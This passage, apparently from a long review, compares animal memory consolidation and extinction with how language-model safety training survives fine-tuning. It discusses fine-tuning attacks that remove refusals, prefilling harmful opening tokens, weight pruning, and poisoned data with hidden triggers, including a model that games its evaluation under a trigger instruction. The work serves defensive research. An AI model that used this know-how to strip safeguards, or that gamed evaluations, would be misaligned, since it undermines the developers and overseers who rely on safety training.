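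The light worked immediately after training or one day later, but not after two days, as Costa, Dines and Lamprecht (2020) note in *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*. By then, the skill may no longer have depended on those spines, or the light may no longer have affected enough of them. A group that includes Yasunori Hayashi has since used light to inactivate cofilin, a protein that synapses need, in the mouse hippocampus. The memory disappeared when they applied the light right after learning and again during later sleep, according to *A New Neural-Optic System Can Manipulate Memories* in Neuroscience News. These experiments also targeted a recent memory.

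### Lost memories that came back

An animal that no longer shows a memory may still have it. Lv and colleagues used the same light-sensitive Rac1 as Hayashi-Takagi's team, but in the hippocampus. They used it throughout the cells that had been active during fear training, not just in selected spines. Light on the fourth day quickly weakened the fear. The fear was back at its usual level by the seventh day, and a drug that blocks Rac1 restored it within hours. When the team gave the drug daily for a week from day 14, it also revived a memory that had faded naturally.

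By contrast, *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* (Gobbo and Cattaneo, 2020) describes the disruption of spines in the motor cortex as irreversible. The two experiments differ in brain region, task, timing and the parts of the cell the light acted on, so they don't show which of these determines whether a loss is permanent.

Hoshiba and colleagues describe an experiment from Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory in which mice received anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from building proteins, immediately after fear training. The drug prevented the synapses from strengthening properly, and the mice later behaved as if they remembered nothing. But the researchers had made the cells that were active during training sensitive to light, and when they switched those cells on directly, the mice froze. Apparently, ordinary reminders needed strong synapses to reach the memory, but the choice of cells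 alone preserved much of what the mice had learned.

A language model can likewise stop showing a behaviour without losing the ability to produce it, so counting refusals alone does not show whether a behaviour was removed or only suppressed. A developer may believe that safety training has removed a harmful ability when the training only suppressed it, and a researcher may believe that an attack has erased a safety disposition when a recoverable trace remains.

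### Recalled memories become vulnerable

A dose of anisomycin soon after learning can prevent consolidation, but it normally has little effect once a memory is stable. In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux found that recalling a stable fear memory can make it vulnerable to the drug again. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* (Bellfy and Kwapis, 2020) describes the procedure. Rats learned to fear a tone that came with a foot shock. A day later, Nader's team played the tone once in a new place, without the shock, and infused anisomycin into the amygdala, a region that fear memories depend on. The next day the rats showed much less fear of the tone. Rats that received the drug without hearing the tone again kept their fear.

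The effect also occurred when recall came 14 days after training, but not when the researchers gave the drug six hours after recall. A recalled memory evidently becomes unstable for a while and has to stabilise again, a process called reconsolidation. Researchers first reported it in 1968, but the field largely forgot it until Nader's study.

Recall alone is often not enough to destabilize a memory. Bellfy and Kwapis stress that the reminder has to include something new. In Nader's experiment, both the place and the absence of the shock were new. When experimenters repeat the familiar tone and shock in the familiar place, the memory stays stable and the drug has no effect. Older and stronger memories also tend to resist destabilization. In *Fear not*, Milton (2019) reports a current view that links these limits to metaplasticity.

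A strong memory may only need more preparation before it can be disrupted. Campbell, Kochli and colleagues (2021), in *Using Extinction-Renewal to Circumvent the Memory Strength Boundary Condition*, gave rats ten pairings of a tone and a shock. One reminder followed by midazolam, a sedative that can disrupt reconsolidation, had no effect on their fear of the tone. But after the rats heard the tone repeatedly without shocks for eight days, one reminder in a new place and the same drug did reduce the fear. Giving the drug before the eight days had no effect. The key result was only narrowly statistically significant, so this is suggestive evidence that a sequence of procedures can weaken a memory that resists one alone.

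Attempts to use this window without drugs have had mixed results. In 2009 Marie Monfils and colleagues reported that fear returned less in rats that were given a single reminder shortly before a long series of tones without shocks. Daniela Schiller's team extended the finding to people in 2010. In 2020 a direct replication of the human study failed, and a reanalysis of the original data found that the main effect depended heavily on questionable decisions about which participants to exclude. These findings cast doubt on the behavioural method, not on Nader's result with anisomycin. Milton notes that researchers disagree about whether the method works through reconsolidation.

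### Extinction and relapse

Playing the tone repeatedly without the shock is called extinction. The animal gradually stops freezing, but mostly because it has learned that the tone is now harmless, and this new memory competes with the old fear. Pavlov knew of several ways the old response can return, and Milton describes three. In spontaneous recovery, it returns with time. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal encounters the feared stimulus again or goes back to the place where it learned the fear. In renewal, it returns when the animal hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction happened. One influential view is that the memory of safety is tied more closely to its setting than the fear is, so the animal tends to show fear in unfamiliar places.

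Extinction probably also weakens the original memory somewhat. Bellfy and Kwapis point out that fear usually returns only in part. Milton cites imaging studies in which extinction eliminated spines that had formed during fear learning. Kastellakis and colleagues report that in another area, the frontal association cortex, fear learning removes spines and extinction adds new ones close to where the old ones were. Extinction therefore seems to reverse some of the original changes and override the rest.

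Safety training looks rather like extinction because it suppresses certain answers but usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The known failures fit this comparison loosely. A model that refuses a plain request but answers it in an unusual setting resembles an animal showing renewal. The attack that removed many refusals with ten harmful examples resembles reinstatement, because a little exposure brought back answers that extensive training had suppressed. Spontaneous recovery has no counterpart because a model's stored weights do not change with time.

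But a refusal also resembles the original fear memory in some ways, because the developer trained it directly and unrelated fine-tuning can disrupt it by ordinary interference. A newly pretrained model also has no habit of obeying harmful requests that would correspond to the rat's fear. It mainly continues text, and it learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them during much the same period of fine-tuning. Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which comparison is better. In rats, they could partly separate the two memories because extinction depends on a particular region of the prefrontal cortex. Doing the same for models would require similar measurements of the weights and internal activity.

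If a refusal is like an original memory, consolidation protects all of it by making its weights harder to change. If it is like extinction, consolidation protects only the suppression of the old abilities, and an attacker who overcomes that suppression finds them intact. Campbell and colleagues cite many experiments in which a drug given after a long series of harmless tones weakened the extinction memory and not the fear, although one study found the opposite.

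### Access to the synapses and to the weights

The animal evidence indicates that consolidation protects memories well against unrelated experience but does not make them impossible to erase. The limits on erasing memories in mice mostly do not apply to a model whose weights are published. Hayashi-Takagi's team had to put a gene into the mice before training and use the light within about a day. An attacker can change any weight at any time and can go back to the original file after a failed attempt. The attacker also does not need the right weights to be labeled, because gradient descent finds them.

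The strength of what was learned may even have different effects in animals and models. A strong fear memory tends to resist disruption after recall. In ordinary fine-tuning, a firmly trained refusal tends to make the first gradient larger, because the harmful answer starts with a high loss. An animal's brain controls how much it changes in response to a surprise, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes a model sets the learning rate.

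## Consolidation rules in artificial networks and their tests on safety training

Machine-learning researchers have adapted synaptic consolidation into training rules that limit changes to the weights an earlier task depends on. When they tried the best-known rule on safety training, it preserved refusals after some kinds of fine-tuning but mostly failed after others. Rehearsing a few hundred refusals during fine-tuning worked much better. Both methods must be built into the fine-tuning program, so they can help a provider who runs that program but cannot stop an attacker who writes a different one.

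### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, citing the mouse experiments on lasting spines as part of their motivation. They observe that many settings of a large network's weights solve a task equally well, so some setting that solves a new task B probably lies close to the one that solved the old task A. Training on B should therefore search near the old weights, staying closest in the weights that matter most to A.

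Bayes' rule makes this precise. If the data for the two tasks are independent, the probability of the weights $\theta$ given both sets of data is

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The last term does not depend on the weights, so it does not affect training. The middle term gives the plausibility of each setting of the weights after task A alone, and it contains everything the network must keep from that task. Training on B with the exact middle term could find the best weights for both tasks without any of A's data.

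Nobody can compute the middle term exactly for a large network. EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the value $\theta^*_{A,i}$ that the weight had after task A. The width of the curve depends on the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's answers:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

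A large $F_i$ means that a small change in the weight alters the answers a lot, so the bell curve is narrow. Near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher information equals the curvature. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, which turns the middle term into a quadratic penalty, and training on B now minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

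In this standard form of importance weighting, the constant $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights with higher Fisher information.

In the team's first test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a different order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally left it too little freedom to learn new tasks, but with EWC it learned them and retained the earlier ones. The team then trained networks on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game up to one point for human-level play. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. Networks trained with EWC learned several games, but did not perform as well as a separate network for each game.

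Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the importance scores by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned the game Breakout. Noise that mostly spared the high-Fisher weights did less harm than equal noise everywhere, so the scores are informative. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much harm as the noise that mostly spared the important weights. The team concluded that EWC's estimates of which weights are unimportant are overconfident. This weakness is worrying for safety training because the penalty leaves those weights free to change.

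### One weight with and without the penalty

Suppose that safety training has left a weight at 0 and that a customer's task has the loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$. If the penalty has strength 9, the program minimises

$$\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{2} + \frac{9\,\theta^2}{2}$$

The slope is $(\theta - 1) + 9\theta$, which is zero at $\theta = 0.1$. The weight stops there, however many passes the program makes through the data. If someone deletes the penalty, the slope becomes $\theta - 1$ and the weight moves toward 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, it passes 0.9 after 21 steps.

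If the data pull $k$ times as hard, the weight stops at $k/(k+9)$, which is halfway for $k = 9$. A customer therefore cannot overcome this penalty by training longer, but might overcome it with more extreme data.

In this example, EWC also limits how much the customer gains from fine-tuning. The customer's loss falls only from 0.5 at the start to 0.405 at $\theta = 0.1$. EWC works well only if the customer's task can be learned by changing other, less protected weights.

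Refusals pose a further problem because confident answers have little Fisher information. In a model that either refuses or complies, a weight that directly sets the log-odds of refusal has Fisher information $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of refusal. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so the penalty for changing the weight shrinks as the model becomes more confident in refusing. This follows from the formula, but how much it matters in a full-sized language model is an open question.

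### Importance scores from the training run

EWC needs a separate phase after task A to compute its scores, and they describe only the point where training ended. Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke proposed with two colleagues in 2017, collects its scores during training. As Zenke and Laborieux explain, it credits each weight with the fall in loss that the weight's own movements produced. Under plain gradient descent, this credit is

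$$\omega_k = \eta \int g_k(t)^2\, dt$$

where $g_k$ is the slope for weight $k$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. Dividing by the squared distance that the weight travelled gives the importance score:

$$\Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the distance, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The score replaces $F_k$ in the EWC penalty. For a quadratic loss $h\theta^2/2$, a weight that moves from $\theta_0$ to the minimum receives a credit of $h\theta_0^2/2$, and its score is $h/2$. This is half the curvature, so the two methods agree in this case up to a constant factor.

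A synapse could plausibly keep such a running total, since it would need information only about its own changes, but it would also need a hidden state to store the total. In a language model, the total would be one extra number per weight. Unlike the Fisher information, it cannot be recovered from the finished weights, because it depends on the path training took.

### Rules that slow a weight down

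Metaplastic rules change how far each weight moves without changing the loss. In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) give every weight a mean and an uncertainty $\sigma$. The mean moves by the slope of the loss times $\sigma^2$, so $\sigma^2$ acts as that weight's learning rate. Because $\sigma^2$ tends towards the inverse of the loss's curvature, the rule relies on much the same information as EWC. A slow pull back towards the starting values keeps the uncertainties from shrinking to zero, which would stop the network from learning.

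A more recent example is SynGAP, which Aguilar, Zainal and Kavehei (2026), in *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning*, published in August 2026. It keeps a moving average $F$ of the Fisher information for each weight and updates the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g(F) \odot \nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad g(F) = 1 - \tanh\big(c\,(F + \delta)\big) + \epsilon$$

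The symbol $\odot$ means weight-by-weight multiplication, and $\tanh$ rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. The constants $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are small, and $\epsilon$ keeps any weight from freezing completely. The program rescales $c$ so that a weight of average importance moves at a chosen fraction of full speed. If that fraction is one half, a weight with five times the average Fisher information moves at less than 1% of full speed, and a weight with no Fisher information moves freely.

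Aguilar and colleagues tested SynGAP on Split CIFAR-100, in which a network learns to recognise a hundred kinds of object, ten at a time. SynGAP reached a final accuracy of 27.3%, compared with 6.8% for EWC++, a version of EWC that updates its scores continuously. A network that remembered only the last ten kinds could score at most 10%, so EWC++ had kept almost nothing. Training on all hundred kinds together gave 67.8%, which shows how much SynGAP still forgot.

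SynGAP also rehearses a small store of old images. Rehearsal without the metaplastic rule scored 17.6%, so the rule added about ten points. On a second image benchmark, SynGAP scored 68.7% and rehearsal alone scored 67.2%, a difference within the variation between runs.

A rule of this kind only delays a weight's movement, because a smaller step doesn't change where the weight ends up, as a spring does. In the one-weight example, ten ordinary steps at a learning rate of 0.1 take the weight from 0 to 0.65. If $g(F)$ is 0.01, the weight still reaches 0.65, but after about 1,050 steps. A customer who can choose the number of passes could therefore overcome the protection by asking for more. The protection also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a very common one, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes, so it would largely cancel a constant reduction that the program had applied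 to those slopes beforehand.

### Safety training as the old task

Alssum and colleagues studied fine-tuning run by the model's owner, treating safety training as task A and a customer's data as task B. They first trained the base Llama-2-7B model on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that sounded harmful, with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming tasks. They used LoRA, a low-compute technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They measured the attack success rate on three collections of harmful requests, with a separate safety model as judge.

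The team compared EWC with five other methods:

- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores harmful prompts together with the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to every possible next word. It penalises the new model for departing from those scores.
- Refresh Learning rehearses stored prompts and refusals, with a brief unlearning step before each update.
- A-GEM stores safety examples too, but uses them only as a check. If a step would raise the loss on them, it removes the conflicting part of the step.
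- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety data. It penalises differences between the internal activity of the new model and that of the safety-trained model on the customer's own examples, a form of distillation.
- MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it takes the larger of the changes that the model had accumulated after safety training and after the customer's task.

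For DER, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\right]$$

where $z$ stands for the stored scores for prompt $x$ and $f_\theta(x)$ for the scores that the model gives now. The stored prompts amounted to 5% of the customer's data, or 250 for mathematics.

The table below shows the results for harmless customer data. The last column is the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt after fine-tuning on code.

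| Method | Attack success after maths | After film reviews | After code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

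EWC, the method closest to synaptic consolidation, did worst. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model had learned the task almost as well as without protection, but it answered 44.8% of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning on code, the model kept most of its refusals, but its code score fell by more than half. The penalty seems to have been too weak for mathematics and too strong for code. Tuning its strength for each task might have worked better, but a provider would have to repeat the tuning for every customer.

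Results on newer models are also mixed. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three models on four harmless tasks in a row and averaged the attack success rate over the stages. EWC lowered this average from 36.7% to 17.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. On HarmBench, a more varied collection of attacks, Llama's rate was 31.0% with EWC and 27.8% without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

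Bach and colleagues' own method drops training examples instead of limiting changes to weights. It keeps the fifth of the examples with slopes closest to the median size, because examples with large slopes damaged safety most. These were often tasks that required a very short answer from a model that usually gave long ones. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 10.2%, compared with 31.1% for a random fifth of the data, so the benefit did not come merely from training on less data. The method needs no safety data, but they tested it only on harmless tasks, and an attacker might be able to write harmful examples with slopes near the median.

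### Why rehearsal beats a penalty on single weights

EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, but a behaviour usually depends on combinations of weights. Suppose a refusal depends on the sum of two weights, both 0 after safety training, and the safety loss is $(\theta_1 + \theta_2)^2/2$. The loss has a curvature of 1 with respect to each weight, so the EWC penalty is $(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)/2$.

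If fine-tuning raises both weights by 1, the safety loss rises by 2 but the EWC penalty is only 1. If it raises one weight by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the refusal is unharmed but the penalty is still 1. The penalty is therefore too small for the harmful change and too large for the harmless one, which could explain how the same method both lost refusals and made code harder to learn.

Rehearsal avoids the problem by running the model on actual safety prompts and measuring how far its answers have drifted. It repeats this measurement at the current weights throughout training, while EWC relies on an approximation from before fine-tuning began. Rehearsal directly checks only the stored prompts, but in tests the protection carried over to other harmful requests.

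Another remedy is to protect combinations of weights. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, compute the Fisher information for pairs of weights as well as single ones and extract the few directions that account for most of it. On average, about eight directions in each set of LoRA matrices accounted for 90%. During fine-tuning, the program removes from each slope $g$ the part that lies along these directions, the columns of a matrix $V$:

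$$\tilde g = g - V V^{\top} g$$

In the example with two weights, the protected direction is the one in which both weights increase equally. A slope of (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which lies along that direction, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. The program keeps only (1, −1). The full method relaxes this filter where safety matters less. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to safety prompts and adds a short rehearsal if refusals drop too far.

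Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. Without protection, a combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. It ended at 52.1 with EWC, 64.8 when one in ten training examples was a safety example, and 85.2 with SafeAnchor. With the relaxed filter alone it ended at 82.4, so most of the benefit came from protecting directions.

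Rehearsal looks much weaker here than in Alssum and colleagues' experiments. Part of the gap may be because the score here covers more than refusals. Damage also accumulated from task to task, since the score with mixed-in safety examples was still 82.5 after the first task. Mixing in examples also teaches only the text of a good answer, whereas DER preserves the model's scores for all the alternatives.

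Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply a similar idea to freezing. They describe the weights in new coordinates, derived from the model's internal activity on safety examples, and freeze the tenth of the coordinates that the safety loss is most sensitive to. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics, they tested it with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around refusals. The average attack success rate was 20.8% without protection, 9.2% when they froze important weights in the usual coordinates and 6.9% when they used the new ones. Most of the reduction in this test therefore came from freezing itself, and using the new coordinates lowered mathematics accuracy by a further 1.4 points.

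### Poisoned customer data

Harmful examples in the customer's data directly remove safety training, in addition to the ordinary forgetting that fine-tuning causes. Alssum and colleagues tested this with three of their methods (DER, A-GEM and LwF), but they had already dropped EWC, so the study does not show how well EWC preserves safety training when the data contains harmful examples.

When one example in ten was harmful, A-GEM's attack success rate rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, depending on the task. A-GEM removes the conflicting part of a step, which works poorly when the conflict is the whole point of the data. DER stayed at 5.9% or less. The team then raised the harmful share of the mathematics data:

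| Harmful share of the data | No protection | LwF | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% |

LwF's protection collapsed when between 10% and 20% of the data was poisoned. LwF compares the old and new models only on the customer's own examples, so it never trains the model on a refusal. On a harmful example, one term of its loss trains the model to give the harmful answer, while the other trains it to match the internal activity of a model that would refuse. Beyond some share of poisoned examples, the first term outweighs the second.

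The low figure at 10% may be unreliable. In the study's main comparisons, the rates for LwF on all three tasks are identical to the decimal with and without poison, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

DER remained effective with 50 stored prompts instead of 250. Its rate at 10% poison was 3.5%, although the data contained 500 harmful examples. On the same mathematics task, DER kept the rate at 7.1% for Mistral-7B and 4.0% for Gemma-2B, compared with about 80% for each without protection.

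DER also caused over-refusal. Its models refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 16.1% after fine-tuning on code. Unprotected models refused about 1%, but they answered nearly everything, so their low rate is weak evidence that they could tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Models trained with LwF refused 3.0% or less. DER's store held only harmful prompts with refusals, which may have taught the models to refuse too readily. Half of the original safety training consisted of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and a provider could add some of those to the store.

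### Clean data and hidden triggers

Rehearsal rests on the assumption that good examples dilute bad ones. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that adding clean data can instead strengthen the effect of bad examples. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

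Their explanation is that the poisoned examples leave it unclear what the hidden trait goes with. Every one of them contains both the name and the number task, and training tends to link the trait to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples show the task without the trait, so only the name is left to explain it. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that the copy shows is

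$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

with $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples. The number $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the share for 5,000 poisoned examples is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. Unrelated data leave it at 3%.

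The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. The model produced no German when general instructions replaced the clean number lists, or with any mixture that lacked names. In a test closer to safety, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its evaluation under a special instruction. Clean answers to the same sort of task raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, with only 970 examples in total.

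Clarke and colleagues did not test the rehearsal of refusals, but their result suggests that it could backfire when an attacker uses a trigger phrase. If the attacker's examples are harmful requests that contain the phrase, the provider's stored prompts are similar requests without it, and the contrast could tie the harmful behaviour to the trigger. The model would then appear safe in tests on requests without the phrase, as did the model that Qi and colleagues trained to respond to three trigger words. The poison that DER resisted contained no deliberate trigger, so DER's low rates are good evidence about untriggered poison only. Clarke and colleagues' result gives no reason to avoid rehearsal when the customer's data are harmless.

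### Protection in the training code

All of these methods add something to the training program:

| Method | What it needs besides weights and data | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old values and Fisher scores | A term in the loss |
| Synaptic intelligence | Old values and a record of the earlier training | A term in the loss |
| SynGAP | A moving average of the Fisher scores and some old examples | The size of each step |
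| DER | Safety prompts and stored outputs | A term in the loss |
| SafeAnchor | Protected directions and safety prompts | The slopes and the loss |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that EWC has to store three values for each synapse: the weight, its old value and the precision of that value. A model needs only the weights to answer requests, so a published model leaves out the other two values. Even if the developer published them, an attacker could ignore them, and the weight in the earlier example would go to 1, just as a Benna-Fusi synapse keeps whatever value it is given once its slow variables are gone.

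If a developer "consolidates" a model with EWC just before release, the released weights are identical to those of the unconsolidated model. Computing the Fisher scores changes no weights, and the penalty and its gradient are both zero at release because every weight is still at its old value.

A metaplastic rule applied during safety training would lead to different weights, but because such a rule protects what the network learned before, it would mainly shield the knowledge from pretraining and make the new refusals harder to learn. In Bonnet and colleagues' method, the model and the training rule are not fully separate, because the network uses the error bars when it answers. But an attacker can reset the error bars, or discard them and train the means by ordinary gradient descent.

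Some rule with hidden states could conceivably still steer safety training to weights that are hard to retrain by ordinary means. Testing this would require releasing such a model to attackers who can choose their own optimiser. Neither Aguilar and colleagues nor Bonnet and colleagues reports such a test, and their benchmarks are image tasks. None of the four studies of safety training discussed above tested a complex-synapse rule or an attacker who controls the training.

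Importance scores could even help an attacker. To a first approximation, changing a weight by $\Delta$ raises the safety loss by $F\Delta^2/2$, where $F$ is the weight's Fisher score. A change of 0.1 in a weight with a score of 9 therefore does as much damage as a change of 1 in a weight with a score of 0.09. A list of the highest-scoring weights would show an attacker where small changes do the most damage, and small changes are more likely to leave the model's other abilities intact. Keeping the list secret would achieve little, since anyone with the weights and a few hundred refusals can compute a similar one, and in practice an attacker can use gradient descent without any list.

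These methods are more promising for people who fine-tune open-weight models without wanting to remove the safeguards. A developer could publish a few hundred safety prompts alongside the weights, and a standard fine-tuning program could rehearse them by default. The developer would not need to publish the stored outputs, because anyone with the original model can generate them.

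## Measurements of where safety training sits in a model

Importance weighting can preserve refusals only if a program can identify the weights they depend on, and only if later training cannot produce harmful answers by changing other weights. Researchers have tested both conditions by deleting weights, freezing them, and comparing the directions in which different kinds of training move a model. They can find small sets of weights that refusals need, but freezing those weights often fails to preserve the refusals because training can still change the answers through other weights.

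### The first words of a reply

Safety training often changes a model less than its refusals suggest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then tested the version of Llama-2 without safety training. When they began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model trained only to continue text can already complete a refusal that has been started for it, so safety training can succeed by changing little except the opening of the model's replies.

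To see whether it does, the team compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) of some prepared harmful answers. The versions differed a lot on the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The team calls this shallow alignment. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

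Pushing the first factor close to 0 makes the whole answer improbable, even if the second factor stays close to 1. An attacker who writes the first tokens removes the first factor from the calculation. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and when given 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

Shallow alignment also helps explain why fine-tuning attacks work so quickly. During fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

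For owner-run fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues proposed protecting the model's outputs at those positions. Their method multiplies the usual gradient for token $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log p_{\text{old}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{new}}(y_t)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and $\beta_t$ sets the strictness. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model gives the token more probability than the old one did. If that probability has risen tenfold, the factor is about 0.02 for $\beta_t = 2$, which the team used for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.89 for $\beta_t = 0.1$, which it used after the fifth. With this rule, 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. The cost to honest customers was small for summarising dialogues but larger for school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

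Training can make alignment deeper. After the same team trained the model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, the five-token attack succeeded in 2.8% of cases. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reported that training in stages raised the average suppression of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on its scale. The deepened Llama-2 was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though the attacks did less damage in several cases. Shallowness therefore seems to explain much of the speed of these attacks, but not why they work at all. Providers also can't use measurements by position in the reply to determine which weights to protect.

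### Deleting and freezing weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights themselves. They scored each weight $W_{ij}$ by

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|\,\right]$$

which estimates how much the loss on a set of examples would change if the weight were zero. Deleting the weights with the highest scores on refusals destroyed the refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but it also cut average accuracy on six ordinary tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. The top safety weights were evidently doing general work too.

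The team therefore also scored the weights on ordinary instructions and dropped any weight from the safety list that ranked high on both. Deleting the weights still on the list, less than 3% of the model's total, made the model comply with nearly every harmful request while accuracy stayed above 0.5. The team counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance. Souly and colleagues found that this method overrates harm, so the experiment is better evidence that the model stopped refusing than that it gave useful answers to harmful requests.

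Deletion shows that refusal depends on these weights, but not whether keeping them fixed is enough to preserve refusal when the other weights change. Wei's team tested this by freezing the top-ranked safety weights and fine-tuning the rest on a few ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
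|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped protect against fine-tuning on ten examples but did almost nothing against fifty, even when two thirds of the model was frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

Kim and colleagues found a larger benefit from freezing weights. In one comparison, fine-tuning a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on a customer's task left an average attack success rate of 53.8%. Freezing the most safety-relevant 10% of weights reduced it to 34.0%, freezing 30% to 21.4%, and freezing 50% to 18.4%. The two results may differ because Alpaca's general instructions probably weaken refusals more than a single task does. Returns still diminished quickly, and with half the model frozen the attack success rate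 was about a third of its level without freezing.

The most optimistic evidence for safety neurons comes from repairing models after fine-tuning. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues first exaggerated the safety training of a Llama-3-8B model by moving its weights further in the direction that safety training had moved them. They then located the safety-critical parts of the exaggerated model and copied them into fine-tuned models, only in the layers where those parts had changed most. This reduced the average harmfulness score from 61.1% to 22.8% across customer datasets with 1% to 30% harmful examples, with no loss of accuracy on the customer's task. Three methods of finding the critical neurons also identified largely the same layers as damaged by fine-tuning.

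This shows that restoring a limited part of a model can bring back many refusals, which is useful to a provider. But the transplanted weights came from a model with stronger safety training than the original, so some of the benefit may come from that stronger training rather than the weights' location. The result is also compatible with Wei's, because a part of the model can be enough to restore refusals but not enough to preserve them while the rest of the model is changing.

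### Directions that safety shares with other skills

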